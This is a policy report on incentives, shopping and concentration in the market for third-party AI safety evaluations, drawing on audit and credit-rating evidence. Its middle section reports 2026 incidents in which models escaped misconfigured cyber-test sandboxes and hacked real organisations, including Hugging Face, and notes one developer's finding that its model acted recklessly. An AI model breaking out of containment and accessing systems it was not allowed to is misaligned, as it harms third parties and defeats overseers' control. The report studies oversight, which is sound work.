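More than half of the fees Enron paid its auditor were for work other than the audit, so a harsh audit would have put more than the audit fee at risk. The scandal shows that having thousands of other clients is not enough to keep an auditor honest with one of them, though a single case can't show how much the extra fees mattered.

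### When every client wants leniency

The arithmetic so far assumes that a harsh report costs the evaluator at most the client it concerns. Other clients may draw conclusions too. Suppose the client that gets the harsh report leaves with probability p, and each of the others leaves with probability r because it has seen how strict the evaluator is. With equal fees, the expected loss, as a share of income, is

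p/N + r(N − 1)/N

If p = 0.5 and the other clients don't care (r = 0), the expected loss is 50% with one client, 10% with five and 5% with ten, so each new client reduces the expected loss from candour. If r is 0.2 instead, the loss is 26% with five clients and 23% with ten, and it never falls below 20% however many clients the evaluator has. Beyond the first few clients, the loss depends more on what the clients want than on how many there are.

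Developers may want a strict evaluator, because a clean report from one is worth more if their customers or insurers read it. If each harsh report brought in extra business worth 10% of every other client's fee, an evaluator with more than six clients would profit from being honest. Credit ratings are a less encouraging precedent. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes the complaint that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since borrowers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues expect similar pressure on AI evaluators that need steady work from developers.

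The best test of the "many clients" argument comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have had to hire environmental auditors since 1996. The rules included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate and had to renew it every two years. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. The state could strike off any auditor that filed false reports.

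The auditors also had many clients. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 42 audit firms that filed 340 reports in the first year, or about eight plants each in the study alone. If its clients paid similar fees, the average firm would have met a 15% limit on the share of fees from any one client.

None of this produced honest reports. The researchers sent engineers to ordinary plants to measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors had. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors put 73% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. Some had probably measured nothing, since plants paid an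 average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples.

### When someone else chose and paid

Duflo and colleagues also ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to see what would change this. They picked 233 of the plants at random, assigned each one an auditor by lot and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

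False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest plants making most of the reduction, although the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at plants that had hired them directly. So the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from better auditors joining the scheme.

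The trial cannot show which part of the package mattered most, because every treated plant got all of it. Reported pollution at those plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped on its own, but the researchers did not randomise that step.

The finding about firms that worked under both systems applies fairly well to AI. It implies that incentives matter even when evaluators have plenty of integrity and professional training, as AI evaluators do. The size of the effect probably does not carry over, because auditors in Gujarat were competing to sell cheap paperwork, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators invent their data. If fees distort an AI evaluation, they are more likely to do so through judgement calls, such as how to score a run in which the model cheated or when to stop looking for better prompts.

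Rechecking is also harder in AI. A second engineer can go back to the same chimney, but a second AI evaluator needs the same checkpoint, harness and computing budget, and may still disagree in good faith. The plants also had good reason to fear a truthful report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. A developer whose model does badly may face nothing worse than bad publicity, so accurate reports alone might change its behaviour less.

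### Evaluators that take no fee

METR takes no fees, so it doesn't depend financially on any developer. But OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the access for 80% of the evaluations on its public list. A developer that dislikes a report can withhold its next model, cut testing time (from three weeks to three days, for example), or refuse to approve publication. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. UK AISI is publicly funded but needs the same cooperation from developers.

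Access is harder to replace than money. An evaluator that loses a paying client can look for another client or a donor. But if OpenAI refuses access to its next unreleased model, the evaluator can't test that model, however many other clients it has. A 15% rule would not help either, because only the developer can grant access to its unreleased models.

Having several clients does help an evaluator in another way, because it makes a developer's refusal to take part easier to notice. If one of the four companies in METR's joint exercise stayed out of a later round, journalists and customers would ask why. This gives the evaluator some bargaining power if it publishes on a regular schedule and names the developers that declined. An evaluator that works one engagement at a time has much less, because outsiders cannot tell a refusal from a scheduling conflict.

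Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can usually test it as an ordinary customer. This weakens a developer's threat to deny the evaluator access, but the test comes too late to affect the release, and the model will have its safeguards on.

An evaluator's employee who hopes to join a developer also has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers in either direction. Evaluators would lose some recruits as a result, since many of the people who know how frontier models work learned it at a developer.

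### Publishing the most favourable of several results

Evaluator shopping means that a developer chooses the evaluator, or chooses to publish the result, most favourable to it. This can distort what the public sees even if every evaluator is honest.

Suppose k evaluators each give a model a risk score. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes only the lowest score, it will be too low by an average of σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, with two evaluators, and 3σ/(2√π), or about 0.85σ, with three. The third column of the table gives the chance that at least one evaluator scores a model below a safety limit when its true risk is one σ above that limit.

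| Evaluators tried | Average understatement | Chance of at least one passing score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 58% |

If the developer had published all three scores, their average would have been unbiased and more precise than any one of them, with a standard deviation of 0.58σ. Shopping for the best score makes extra testing mislead the public instead of informing it. A developer can do the same with one evaluator by commissioning tests of three versions of a safeguard and publishing only the best score, unless it releases exactly the version that earned it.

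Shared methods reduce the scope for this. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of ρ because they use the same tasks or graders, the understatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, the lowest of three scores is too low by 0.60σ instead of 0.85σ. However, the errors that the evaluators share remain in every score.

The simplest remedy is for developers to name every evaluator they use, including those whose results they do not publish. Readers who know that a score was the lowest of three can at least discount it. But disclosure does not help if developers know beforehand which evaluators are consistently more lenient. A developer can then hire the most lenient of three, run one test and publish the result in full. The score is just as biased, but there is no unpublished report to disclose. Preventing this requires taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

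There is no good public evidence of how often AI developers shop for evaluators, and they may have had little chance to, since there are so few. Credit ratings suggest that the risk is greatest for unreleased models. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rate nearly all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so a company gains little by avoiding them. The agencies can do this because companies publish their accounts. Issuers of complex products, such as bundles of mortgages, can prevent a rating by withholding information. An AI developer can similarly withhold access to an unreleased model, whereas anyone can test a released one.

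### Whether more evaluators would help

Bringing in competitors is a natural answer to a small group of comfortable evaluators. Many officials hoped that competition would improve credit ratings, which had come almost entirely from Moody's and S&P until a third agency, Fitch, began to grow. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew more in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares those where it had become a serious rival with those where it had not.

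They found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where they faced more competition from Fitch. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. With controls for each company's characteristics, the figure was about one in nine. The ratings also predicted default less well. In one comparison, companies in the riskier "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely as the rest to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

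Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that reputation became less valuable. An agency gives up easy profits now to protect its reputation because it expects large profits later. If a competitor will take some of those later profits anyway, the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. They doubt that ratings shopping explains the result, since Moody's and S&P rated almost every bond regardless.

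A later paper, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015), disputes this finding. It also measured competition by Fitch's market share, but found no relation between that share and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had themselves cited a study of insurance companies' ratings in which the arrival of a second agency made ratings more informative. The evidence is too mixed to conclude that competition makes raters lenient, or to rely on it to make them strict.

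How soon anyone can check a rating may explain part of the disagreement. A bond rating can take ten or twenty years to prove right or wrong. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with share analysts, who make short-term predictions and are paid indirectly by investors. Other research has found that competition helps among share analysts. AI evaluations vary in how soon they can be checked. If an evaluator certifies a safeguard as robust and users break it within a week, everyone will know, but a judgement that a model could not escape its developer's control may go untested for years. New competitors are therefore more likely to improve evaluations of safeguards than evaluations of loss of control.

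Duflo and colleagues cite more direct evidence about the effect of who pays, from a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as expected if fee dependence affects ratings.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for mandatory disclosure of financial ties.

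| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | The developer's choice of a lenient evaluator | The developer's control of access |
| Pooled levy | The link between a developer's fee and its own report | Dependence on the managers of the pool |
| Payment by insurers | The payer's wish for a flattering result | Harms that the policy does not cover |
| Fixed fees | Any reward for a good result | The fear of losing the next contract |
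| Rotation | Long, comfortable relationships | The wish to please the next client |
| Separating tests from advice | Evaluators judging their own recommendations | Dependence on the fees for testing |

Assigning evaluators to developers does the most to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, giving each audit firm a number of plants that matched its capacity. For AI, a government institute could run a separate draw for each subject, because a group that tests cyberattack skills cannot do the work of virologists. Developers would object to giving unreleased models to an evaluator they did not choose, and they would probably want a veto. If three evaluators differ in strictness and the developer may exclude one before the draw, it will exclude the strictest and, on average, keep half the advantage of a free choice.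 Developers should therefore have to state a security reason for any veto.

A pooled levy would charge every developer, perhaps in proportion to its revenue or computing power, and pay evaluators from the common fund. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that developers should bear much of the cost of evaluation because they gain the most from advanced models, but that this is no reason to let them do the evaluating. The levy has to be compulsory, because a company that supplied 40% of a voluntary fund could threaten to leave, and evaluators would again depend indirectly on its money. Some evaluators would get all their income from the fund, so developers should not appoint its managers. The Gujarat trial offers little guidance on levies because the researchers raised the money themselves rather than asking the plants to contribute.

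Charging the readers of a report would be simpler in principle. Credit rating agencies once did this, but the usual practice changed in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying let investors share reports without paying. An AI evaluation that anyone can forward would have the same problem.

Insurers have a stronger reason than other readers to pay for evaluations. An insurer that covers a developer loses money if an evaluator understates the risk, so it wants accuracy more than the developer does. But it has no financial stake in losses above its policy limit. With a limit of $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster is no worse for the insurer than a $1 billion one, and frontier evaluations are mostly about the largest harms. Insurers are also asking to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require frontier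 developers that sell to governments to have explicit AI cover. Until then, insurers can pay for only a small part of the testing.

Fixed fees are the easiest reform, and Apollo Research already charges a rate that does not depend on the result. IESBA bars audit firms from charging contingent fees for audits, even through an intermediary. In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to be paid in advance, so that a disappointed issuer could not withhold the fee. A fixed fee can still be too low. In Gujarat, the market price did not cover real measurements, and an AI evaluator on a tight fixed fee would save money by doing fewer runs or less elicitation. An accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat is riskier in AI. If accuracy were judged against a second evaluator's result, each evaluator would have a reason to report what it expected the other to find.

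Rotation alone has a poor record, since false reports were widespread in Gujarat despite its three-year limit. After Enron, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not require it. Rotating AI evaluators would also make results harder to compare over time. Keeping the same evaluator but changing the staff who lead the work every few years would avoid some of this problem.

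These measures depend on one another, as Duflo and colleagues point out. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. If clients can choose their evaluator, they will still find a lenient one more attractive, even when a central pool pays a fixed fee. Rechecks are weak without random assignment because evaluators known for leniency continue to win business. Without rechecks, side payments can easily undermine higher pay. This argument is reasoning rather than a result of the trial, but it is a good reason not to adopt only the cheapest measure.

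Separating tests from advice is the exception, because each evaluator can do it alone. American law now limits the other services that audit firms may sell to companies they audit, and IESBA forbids firms to let such services influence the audit fee. METR charges for neither tests nor advice, so it has no consulting income to protect, but it may still be reluctant to criticise a safety policy that it helped to write. Banning evaluators from giving any advice would waste the knowledge of the few specialists in the field. Evaluators could instead divide the work by client. One would advise OpenAI and test Anthropic's models, another would do the reverse, and neither would test a developer until several years after advising it.

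## What happens when a few evaluators test most developers

A developer can divide advice and testing between two evaluators only if both can do the same work. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up with about 45 staff, to test their models' cyberattack skills, according to The Indian Express. That year, one fault in Irregular's test environment affected all four developers.

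### One fault at four developers

Irregular builds imitation company networks and scores how well a model attacks them. The machines in these tests should have been cut off from the internet, and Anthropic and OpenAI both told their models that the machines had no internet access. A misconfiguration left some machines online, and models from all four developers got into the systems of real organisations.

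Anthropic discovered this only because of a separate incident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) links that breach to Irregular too, but OpenAI describes it as separate. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began to review its old transcripts on 23 July, stopped all cyber tests that day, and had found three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of those runs, all involving Irregular's environment, Claude had entered real systems. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July.

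| Developer | When the incidents happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From January 2026 | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Not published | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | From Irregular, date not published | 5 August |
| Google | May | From Irregular, end of July | 18 September |

Google confirmed the hacks 50 days after Anthropic's disclosure, and only after a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google told reporters that it had seen no need to announce them publicly because its model did no damage, and that it had made sure the three companies knew.

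Accounts differ on who told whom. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Irregular's claim that it told all the affected developers in late July. That can't be quite right for Anthropic, which says it told Irregular. Irregular has also credited Anthropic with finding the problem, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. The Irish Times reports that the Hugging Face breach led Irregular to warn Google, and it doesn't mention Anthropic's review. According to Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*, Meta said that Irregular notified it immediately after the incident. But Meta's test was in early July, probably weeks before Irregular knew of the fault, so "immediately" presumably means soon after the discovery.

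Anthropic's first review missed a batch of transcripts, which its staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. Neither Irregular nor its clients had noticed anything for about six months.

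### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from August, describes one underlying issue that began in a single test scenario. Staff had invented a company name for the target, and their background check missed that it matched a real web domain. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. The post adds that the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design, so existing monitoring software flags too much to be useful.

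The rate is plausible. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500, although that total probably includes tests by other evaluators. A reviewer who read a random 1% of those transcripts would have had a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Reading every transcript was hardly possible either. If a test produced 3,000 transcripts and each took ten minutes to read, 21 of Irregular's roughly 45 staff would need three full working days to read them all.

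But the fault was much easier to find than its consequences. Routinely trying to load an outside website from each machine would have exposed it before a test began, without anyone reading a transcript. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of this kind by either company would have helped. The short turnaround better explains why Irregular missed a few bad runs among thousands than why the machines were online.

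The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security experts who found Irregular's post evasive. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that it gave no dates and no criteria outsiders could use to verify the improvements. The post also omitted the total number of incidents. Woodward added that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec thought Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling the service.

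Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, which also casts doubt on Irregular's claim that the issue began in one. If Anthropic is right, the fault was in something the scenarios had in common. For a shared evaluator, such a fault is worse than one badly designed test, because equipment used across tests can affect every client.

Irregular also wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google had not yet done so. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not tell a reporter on 7 August whether other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. Confidentiality terms may have prevented it from answering the reporter, but the public believed for six more weeks that the fault had affected only three developers.

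Some of the criticism goes too far. Irregular states in its post that the affected organisations had been notified, although The Record reported that the post did not say whether they had (Irregular may have added that statement later). Irregular also blamed human oversight and called the real domain little known. Both explanations can be true, because staff can easily overlook an obscure domain, but Woodward saw a contradiction between them.

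In August, Irregular promised a white paper on safer testing. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that on 3 November the paper was still unpublished and had no publication date. That day, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg conference that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and cited time pressure. Anthropic had described the cause as a misunderstanding between the two companies. These explanations call for different remedies, because a technical check catches a wrong setting but may not reveal that two companies have different ideas of what the setting should be.

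*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the incidents came from one misconfigured environment and so show a problem with managing suppliers, rather than four separate losses of control that would show what models can do. This explains why four developers had incidents in the same months, but it does not excuse what the models did once they were online. Anthropic first called its incidents mainly operational failures, but after a longer study it concluded that its models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Irregular, by contrast, wrote that the main incident revealed nothing notable about any model's behaviour.

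UK AISI had an incident of its own in a cyber test that July, so public bodies are not exempt.

### How one client's review helped the others

Because all four developers used Irregular, its mistake affected all of them, when with separate evaluators it would have affected only one. But sharing an evaluator also meant that Anthropic's review helped its competitors. OpenAI knew about the fault two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, and Google knew by the end of the month. Neither has claimed to have found it on its own. The other three developers needed the warning because they shared the faulty environment, so this benefit only partly makes up for the harm.

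A shared evaluator should be better placed than any one client to notice a rare fault, because it holds all its clients' records. If a fault causes an incident once in 10,000 simulations and each client's tests include 3,000, a single client has a 26% chance of having at least one incident in its records. An evaluator with five such clients has a 78% chance. The larger sample helps only if somebody examines it, and Irregular had apparently not looked for such cases before Anthropic's call.

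Each client also has a reason to leave the checking to the others. Suppose a full review costs $0.5 million and would save each of four developers $0.3 million. The review is worth doing because it would save $1.2 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone. The clients could split the cost, or the evaluator could do the review and include it in everyone's price. In 2026, Anthropic did the checking for its own reasons, after OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach alarmed it. If OpenAI had kept the breach secret, the fault might have lasted much longer.

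### When every developer gets the same wrong answer

Irregular's fault made its tests unsafe. A shared evaluator can also make a less noticeable mistake, by overlooking a dangerous ability in every model it tests. Suppose five developers' models all have the same dangerous ability, and any evaluator misses it with probability 0.2. On average, the ability goes unnoticed in the models of 5 × 0.2 = 1 developer, whether or not the developers share an evaluator.

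Sharing an evaluator changes how misses are distributed across developers. If an evaluator has a 0.2 chance of missing a hazard and makes a single judgement for five developers, it misses the hazard at all five or at none, so the chance of a miss at all five is 0.2. With five independent evaluators, that chance is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, about 1 in 3,000.

Evaluators are rarely independent, because they borrow tasks, software and ideas from one another. Let s be the share of the time that a common blind spot makes all five succeed or fail together, and suppose that otherwise they work independently. The chance that all five miss the hazard is then

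0.2s + 0.00032(1 − s)

With s at one half, this is about 0.10.

| Arrangement | Average number of misses | Chance that at least one developer's hazard goes unnoticed | Chance that all five go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared evaluator | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Five independent evaluators | 1 | 0.67 | 0.00032 |
| Five evaluators with a common blind spot half the time | 1 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

If five firms share a blind spot half the time, replacing one firm with five therefore only halves the chance that every evaluator misses a problem. Even if they share one only 5% of the time (s = 0.05), the chance is about 0.01, some 30 times the figure for independent evaluators. A common standard can thus bring back much of the risk that the extra firms removed. For instance, METR and UK AISI both use the Inspect software, so a bug in it could distort the results of both.

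The table also supports sharing an evaluator when one dangerous model is enough to cause harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can use whichever model provides it, so what matters is the chance that at least one developer's hazard goes unnoticed, which is 0.20 with a shared evaluator and 0.67 with five independent ones. The chance that every developer's hazard goes unnoticed matters more when the harm depends on all the models failing together, or when customers need at least one safe alternative.

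Letting evaluators share warnings can resolve this conflict in favour of variety. With five independent evaluators, at least one will almost certainly find the hazard. If it may warn the others, all five developers can act, and the only remaining danger is that all five evaluators miss the hazard, which has a probability of 0.00032. If confidentiality rules prevent the warning, one developer remains exposed on average, the same as with a single evaluator. A clause that permits hazard warnings between clients is therefore worth more when the evaluators are more varied.

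The calculation assumes that all evaluators are equally good, but new ones may be worse. If five new firms each missed the hazard 40% of the time, two developers would be exposed on average instead of one. The chance that all five missed it would still be only about 0.01. Brundage and colleagues want the number of audit providers to grow quickly without a loss of quality, which will be difficult while experienced staff are scarce.

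### Other costs of concentration

Queues become a problem when an evaluator runs close to full capacity. In a simple model with one team and requests that arrive at random, the average wait is the average length of a job multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the time the team is busy. If jobs take a week on average, clients wait an average of a week and a half when the team is busy 60% of the time, and nine weeks when it is busy 90% of the time. Real waits could be longer, because competing developers often launch models within weeks of one another.

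One large evaluator usually has shorter queues than five small ones with the same total staff, since no team sits idle while another has a backlog. But when it stops working, testing stops for every developer that relies on it. It will also be tempted to rush, and the time pressure that Lahav mentioned shows what can go wrong when evaluators do.

An evaluator with several clients is also an attractive target for thieves. It may hold transcripts from several developers' unreleased models and have access to versions without safeguards. If every evaluator were equally likely to be broken into, sharing one would not change the average number of developers exposed, just as it did not change the average number of misses. But a thief has more to gain from a shared evaluator and will probably try harder. A bigger firm can afford better security, which offsets some of the added risk. Irregular says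 it has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data.

Developers may find it hard to replace an evaluator that has made a serious mistake, because a new one would have to build its own test networks and its scores would not be comparable with the old ones. Globes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular after the incidents. This may well have been sensible, because Irregular has fixed the fault and has a strong reason to avoid another. But outsiders can't tell whether the two developers were satisfied with Irregular or had no alternative.

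The shortage also affects who can investigate a failure, because almost any qualified investigator will have ties to the companies involved. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to examine all four of its incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents happened. That is far more than Irregular's own post offered the public. But METR depends on Anthropic for access to models, and staff working on the investigation cannot test anything else during that time.

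A dominant evaluator also influences what counts as safe, because it decides what to measure. If four developers rely on one firm's scenarios to define cyber risk, a hazard missing from those scenarios goes unmeasured at all four, even if every score is correct. Anthropic admits that before these incidents it had never tested how a model behaves in a cyber exercise that cannot be solved within its limits and gives mixed signals about whether it is real. Its cyber tests measured how well a model could attack, but provided much less information about whether the model would stay within bounds. A second evaluator with other interests might have tested for this earlier. The dominant evaluator's influence grows once developers and governments adopt its methods as a standard.

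### The audit market after it fell to four firms

Financial auditing has had this problem for longer. Eight large firms dominated the market until 1989. Mergers cut them to five by 1998, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office found that these four audited 78% of American public companies, which made 99% of all public companies' sales.

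The office did not find clear evidence that the mergers had raised prices or lowered quality. It looked again in 2008 and saw no need for immediate action. But concentration had left large companies with little choice, and most of those it surveyed thought they had three or fewer options. A company with four possible auditors may already use one, be barred from hiring another because it buys consultancy from that firm, and be reluctant to hire a third because it audits a close competitor.

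Punishing a bad auditor became harder too. In 2005, KPMG admitted to fraud in selling tax shelters. Federal prosecutors let it pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor instead of putting it on trial. Many observers concluded that the prosecutors feared reducing the four large audit firms to three. If that is right, each remaining firm had some protection from the kind of prosecution that had destroyed Andersen, because losing another firm would leave too few auditors. Governments that rely on two or three evaluators for cyber or biological tests could face the same choice.

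Andersen's clients found new auditors within months. Many of its partners and staff moved to the remaining firms, and the accounting rules they worked by were public. If an AI evaluator collapsed, its staff could probably also find work with others, but the private tasks, human baselines and records of past runs needed to compare new models with old ones might be lost. Evaluators could reduce this risk by depositing copies with a public body, which would release them to a successor only if the evaluator closed. Tests could also leak from the deposit, so it would need strong encryption and few keyholders.

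In 2019 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority recommended that most of the largest listed companies be required to appoint two auditors, at least one of them from outside the four big firms, but the government did not make this compulsory. France has long required joint audits for many companies, but research has not established that this improves audit quality. Two auditors that divide the accounts provide less of a second opinion than two that check the same figures, and AI evaluators that divide a model's risks by subject have the same limitation.

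### Spreading the risk, and what it costs

A second evaluator reduces missed hazards only if it works differently from the first. In the earlier cost example, five developers shared a $2 million test suite and each paid another $0.2 million for its own test. A second evaluator with its own suite would add $0.6 million per developer, doubling the cost. If the two evaluators made mistakes independently, the chance of missing a hazard would fall from 0.20 to 0.04, but it would fall only to 0.12 if they shared a blind spot half the time.

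A developer could instead pay a second evaluator $0.2 million to rerun the first one's tests, including any flaws in their design. If the two shared a blind spot 90% of the time, the chance that both miss the hazard would fall only from 0.20 to 0.184. That is a reduction of 1.6 percentage points for $0.2 million, compared with 16 points for $0.6 million from an independent suite. Per point of risk removed, the cheap option costs more than three times as much. It becomes the better buy only if the rerun shares the original's blind spots less than two-thirds of the time. (All these figures are illustrative.)

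Developers could reserve a second full evaluation for models that come close to a danger threshold, where a miss would do the most harm. The second team should choose its own tasks and scoring rules before it sees the first team's results, because people who know the expected answer tend to stop looking once they reach it. Different methods make scores harder to compare, so both teams might run a small common set of tests and spend the rest of their time on tests of their own.

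Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators who lack some of the necessary expertise form consortia or hire subcontractors. This would help small firms enter the market, but it could also hide concentration. If three evaluators rent their test network from the same subcontractor, one misconfiguration could affect all three, yet they would look independent to readers of their reports. Reports should therefore name any important supplier of tasks, software or test equipment.

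More evaluators also mean more test environments that can go wrong. If each environment has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault in a given year, two have a 19% chance of at least one. Only an inspection of Irregular's equipment or better monitoring of its tests would have prevented its incidents, so adding a second evaluator would not have helped. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside evaluators must meet before they test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Checking a test environment's security is cheap compared with a second evaluation. A security engineer can test in a few days whether a network is isolated, and can repeat the most important checks automatically before each run.

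Developers are also responsible for checks of this kind, whatever the contract says. After Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta about its own containment and monitoring, although Meta had blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration. Developers that expect to be held responsible for an evaluator's mistakes have good reason to inspect its equipment before testing begins.

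Public back-up capacity would help when a private evaluator has to stop, but the summer of 2026 showed its limits. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the British institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident and could resume most of its testing only around 1 October. Irregular had also switched off its affected test. Two of the main cyber evaluators were therefore partly unavailable at the same time, because of unrelated faults that became known within days of each other.

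A useful reserve needs its own equipment and its own staff, with time to spare. Ten specialists at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $3 million, as much as all five developers paid for testing in the example above. Governments may hesitate to pay experts to wait for an emergency, but the experts could spend quiet periods repeating a sample of private evaluators' work. This would keep their skills current and provide some of the second opinions that developers won't pay for. They would need access agreements with developers beforehand, because negotiating them during a crisis could take longer than the crisis lasts.

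Keeping better records is the least expensive remedy. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that clients be able to learn, months later, whether their tests ran on a set-up that turned out to be faulty. The evaluator would therefore need to record which version and settings each run used. Even a run that harmed nobody could have produced an inflated score, because a model on a machine mistakenly connected to the internet might have looked up help that its competitors did not have. Irregular's public account does not mention any such effect on past results. Clients with the right to ask could find out, and could tell readers which of their published scores are still valid.

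## How laws, accreditation and pledges shape the market

A law can require every auditor to keep its old records, whereas a client can negotiate a right only to its own evaluator's. California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, will require registered AI auditors to keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years. Laws can also change the market by determining which developers must buy an assessment, who may sell one and what the assessor has to check.

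### The European code

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signatories agree to test these models themselves and to have outside evaluators test them too. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, skill in testing models and adequate security. They must be independent of the developer, which must not control their conclusions.

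A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the signatory looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and failed to appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

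The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, since a strict rule could block a release just because two or three organisations were fully booked. But it also rewards a half-hearted search, because a developer that offers three days of access and a low fee may well find no willing evaluator.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the full evaluation results go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. The AI Act duties behind the Code began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect a year later. The Code lets evaluators choose different tasks, so two signatories can both comply without producing comparable results.

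### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois created the first guaranteed American market for AI safety audits by requiring independent audits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them.

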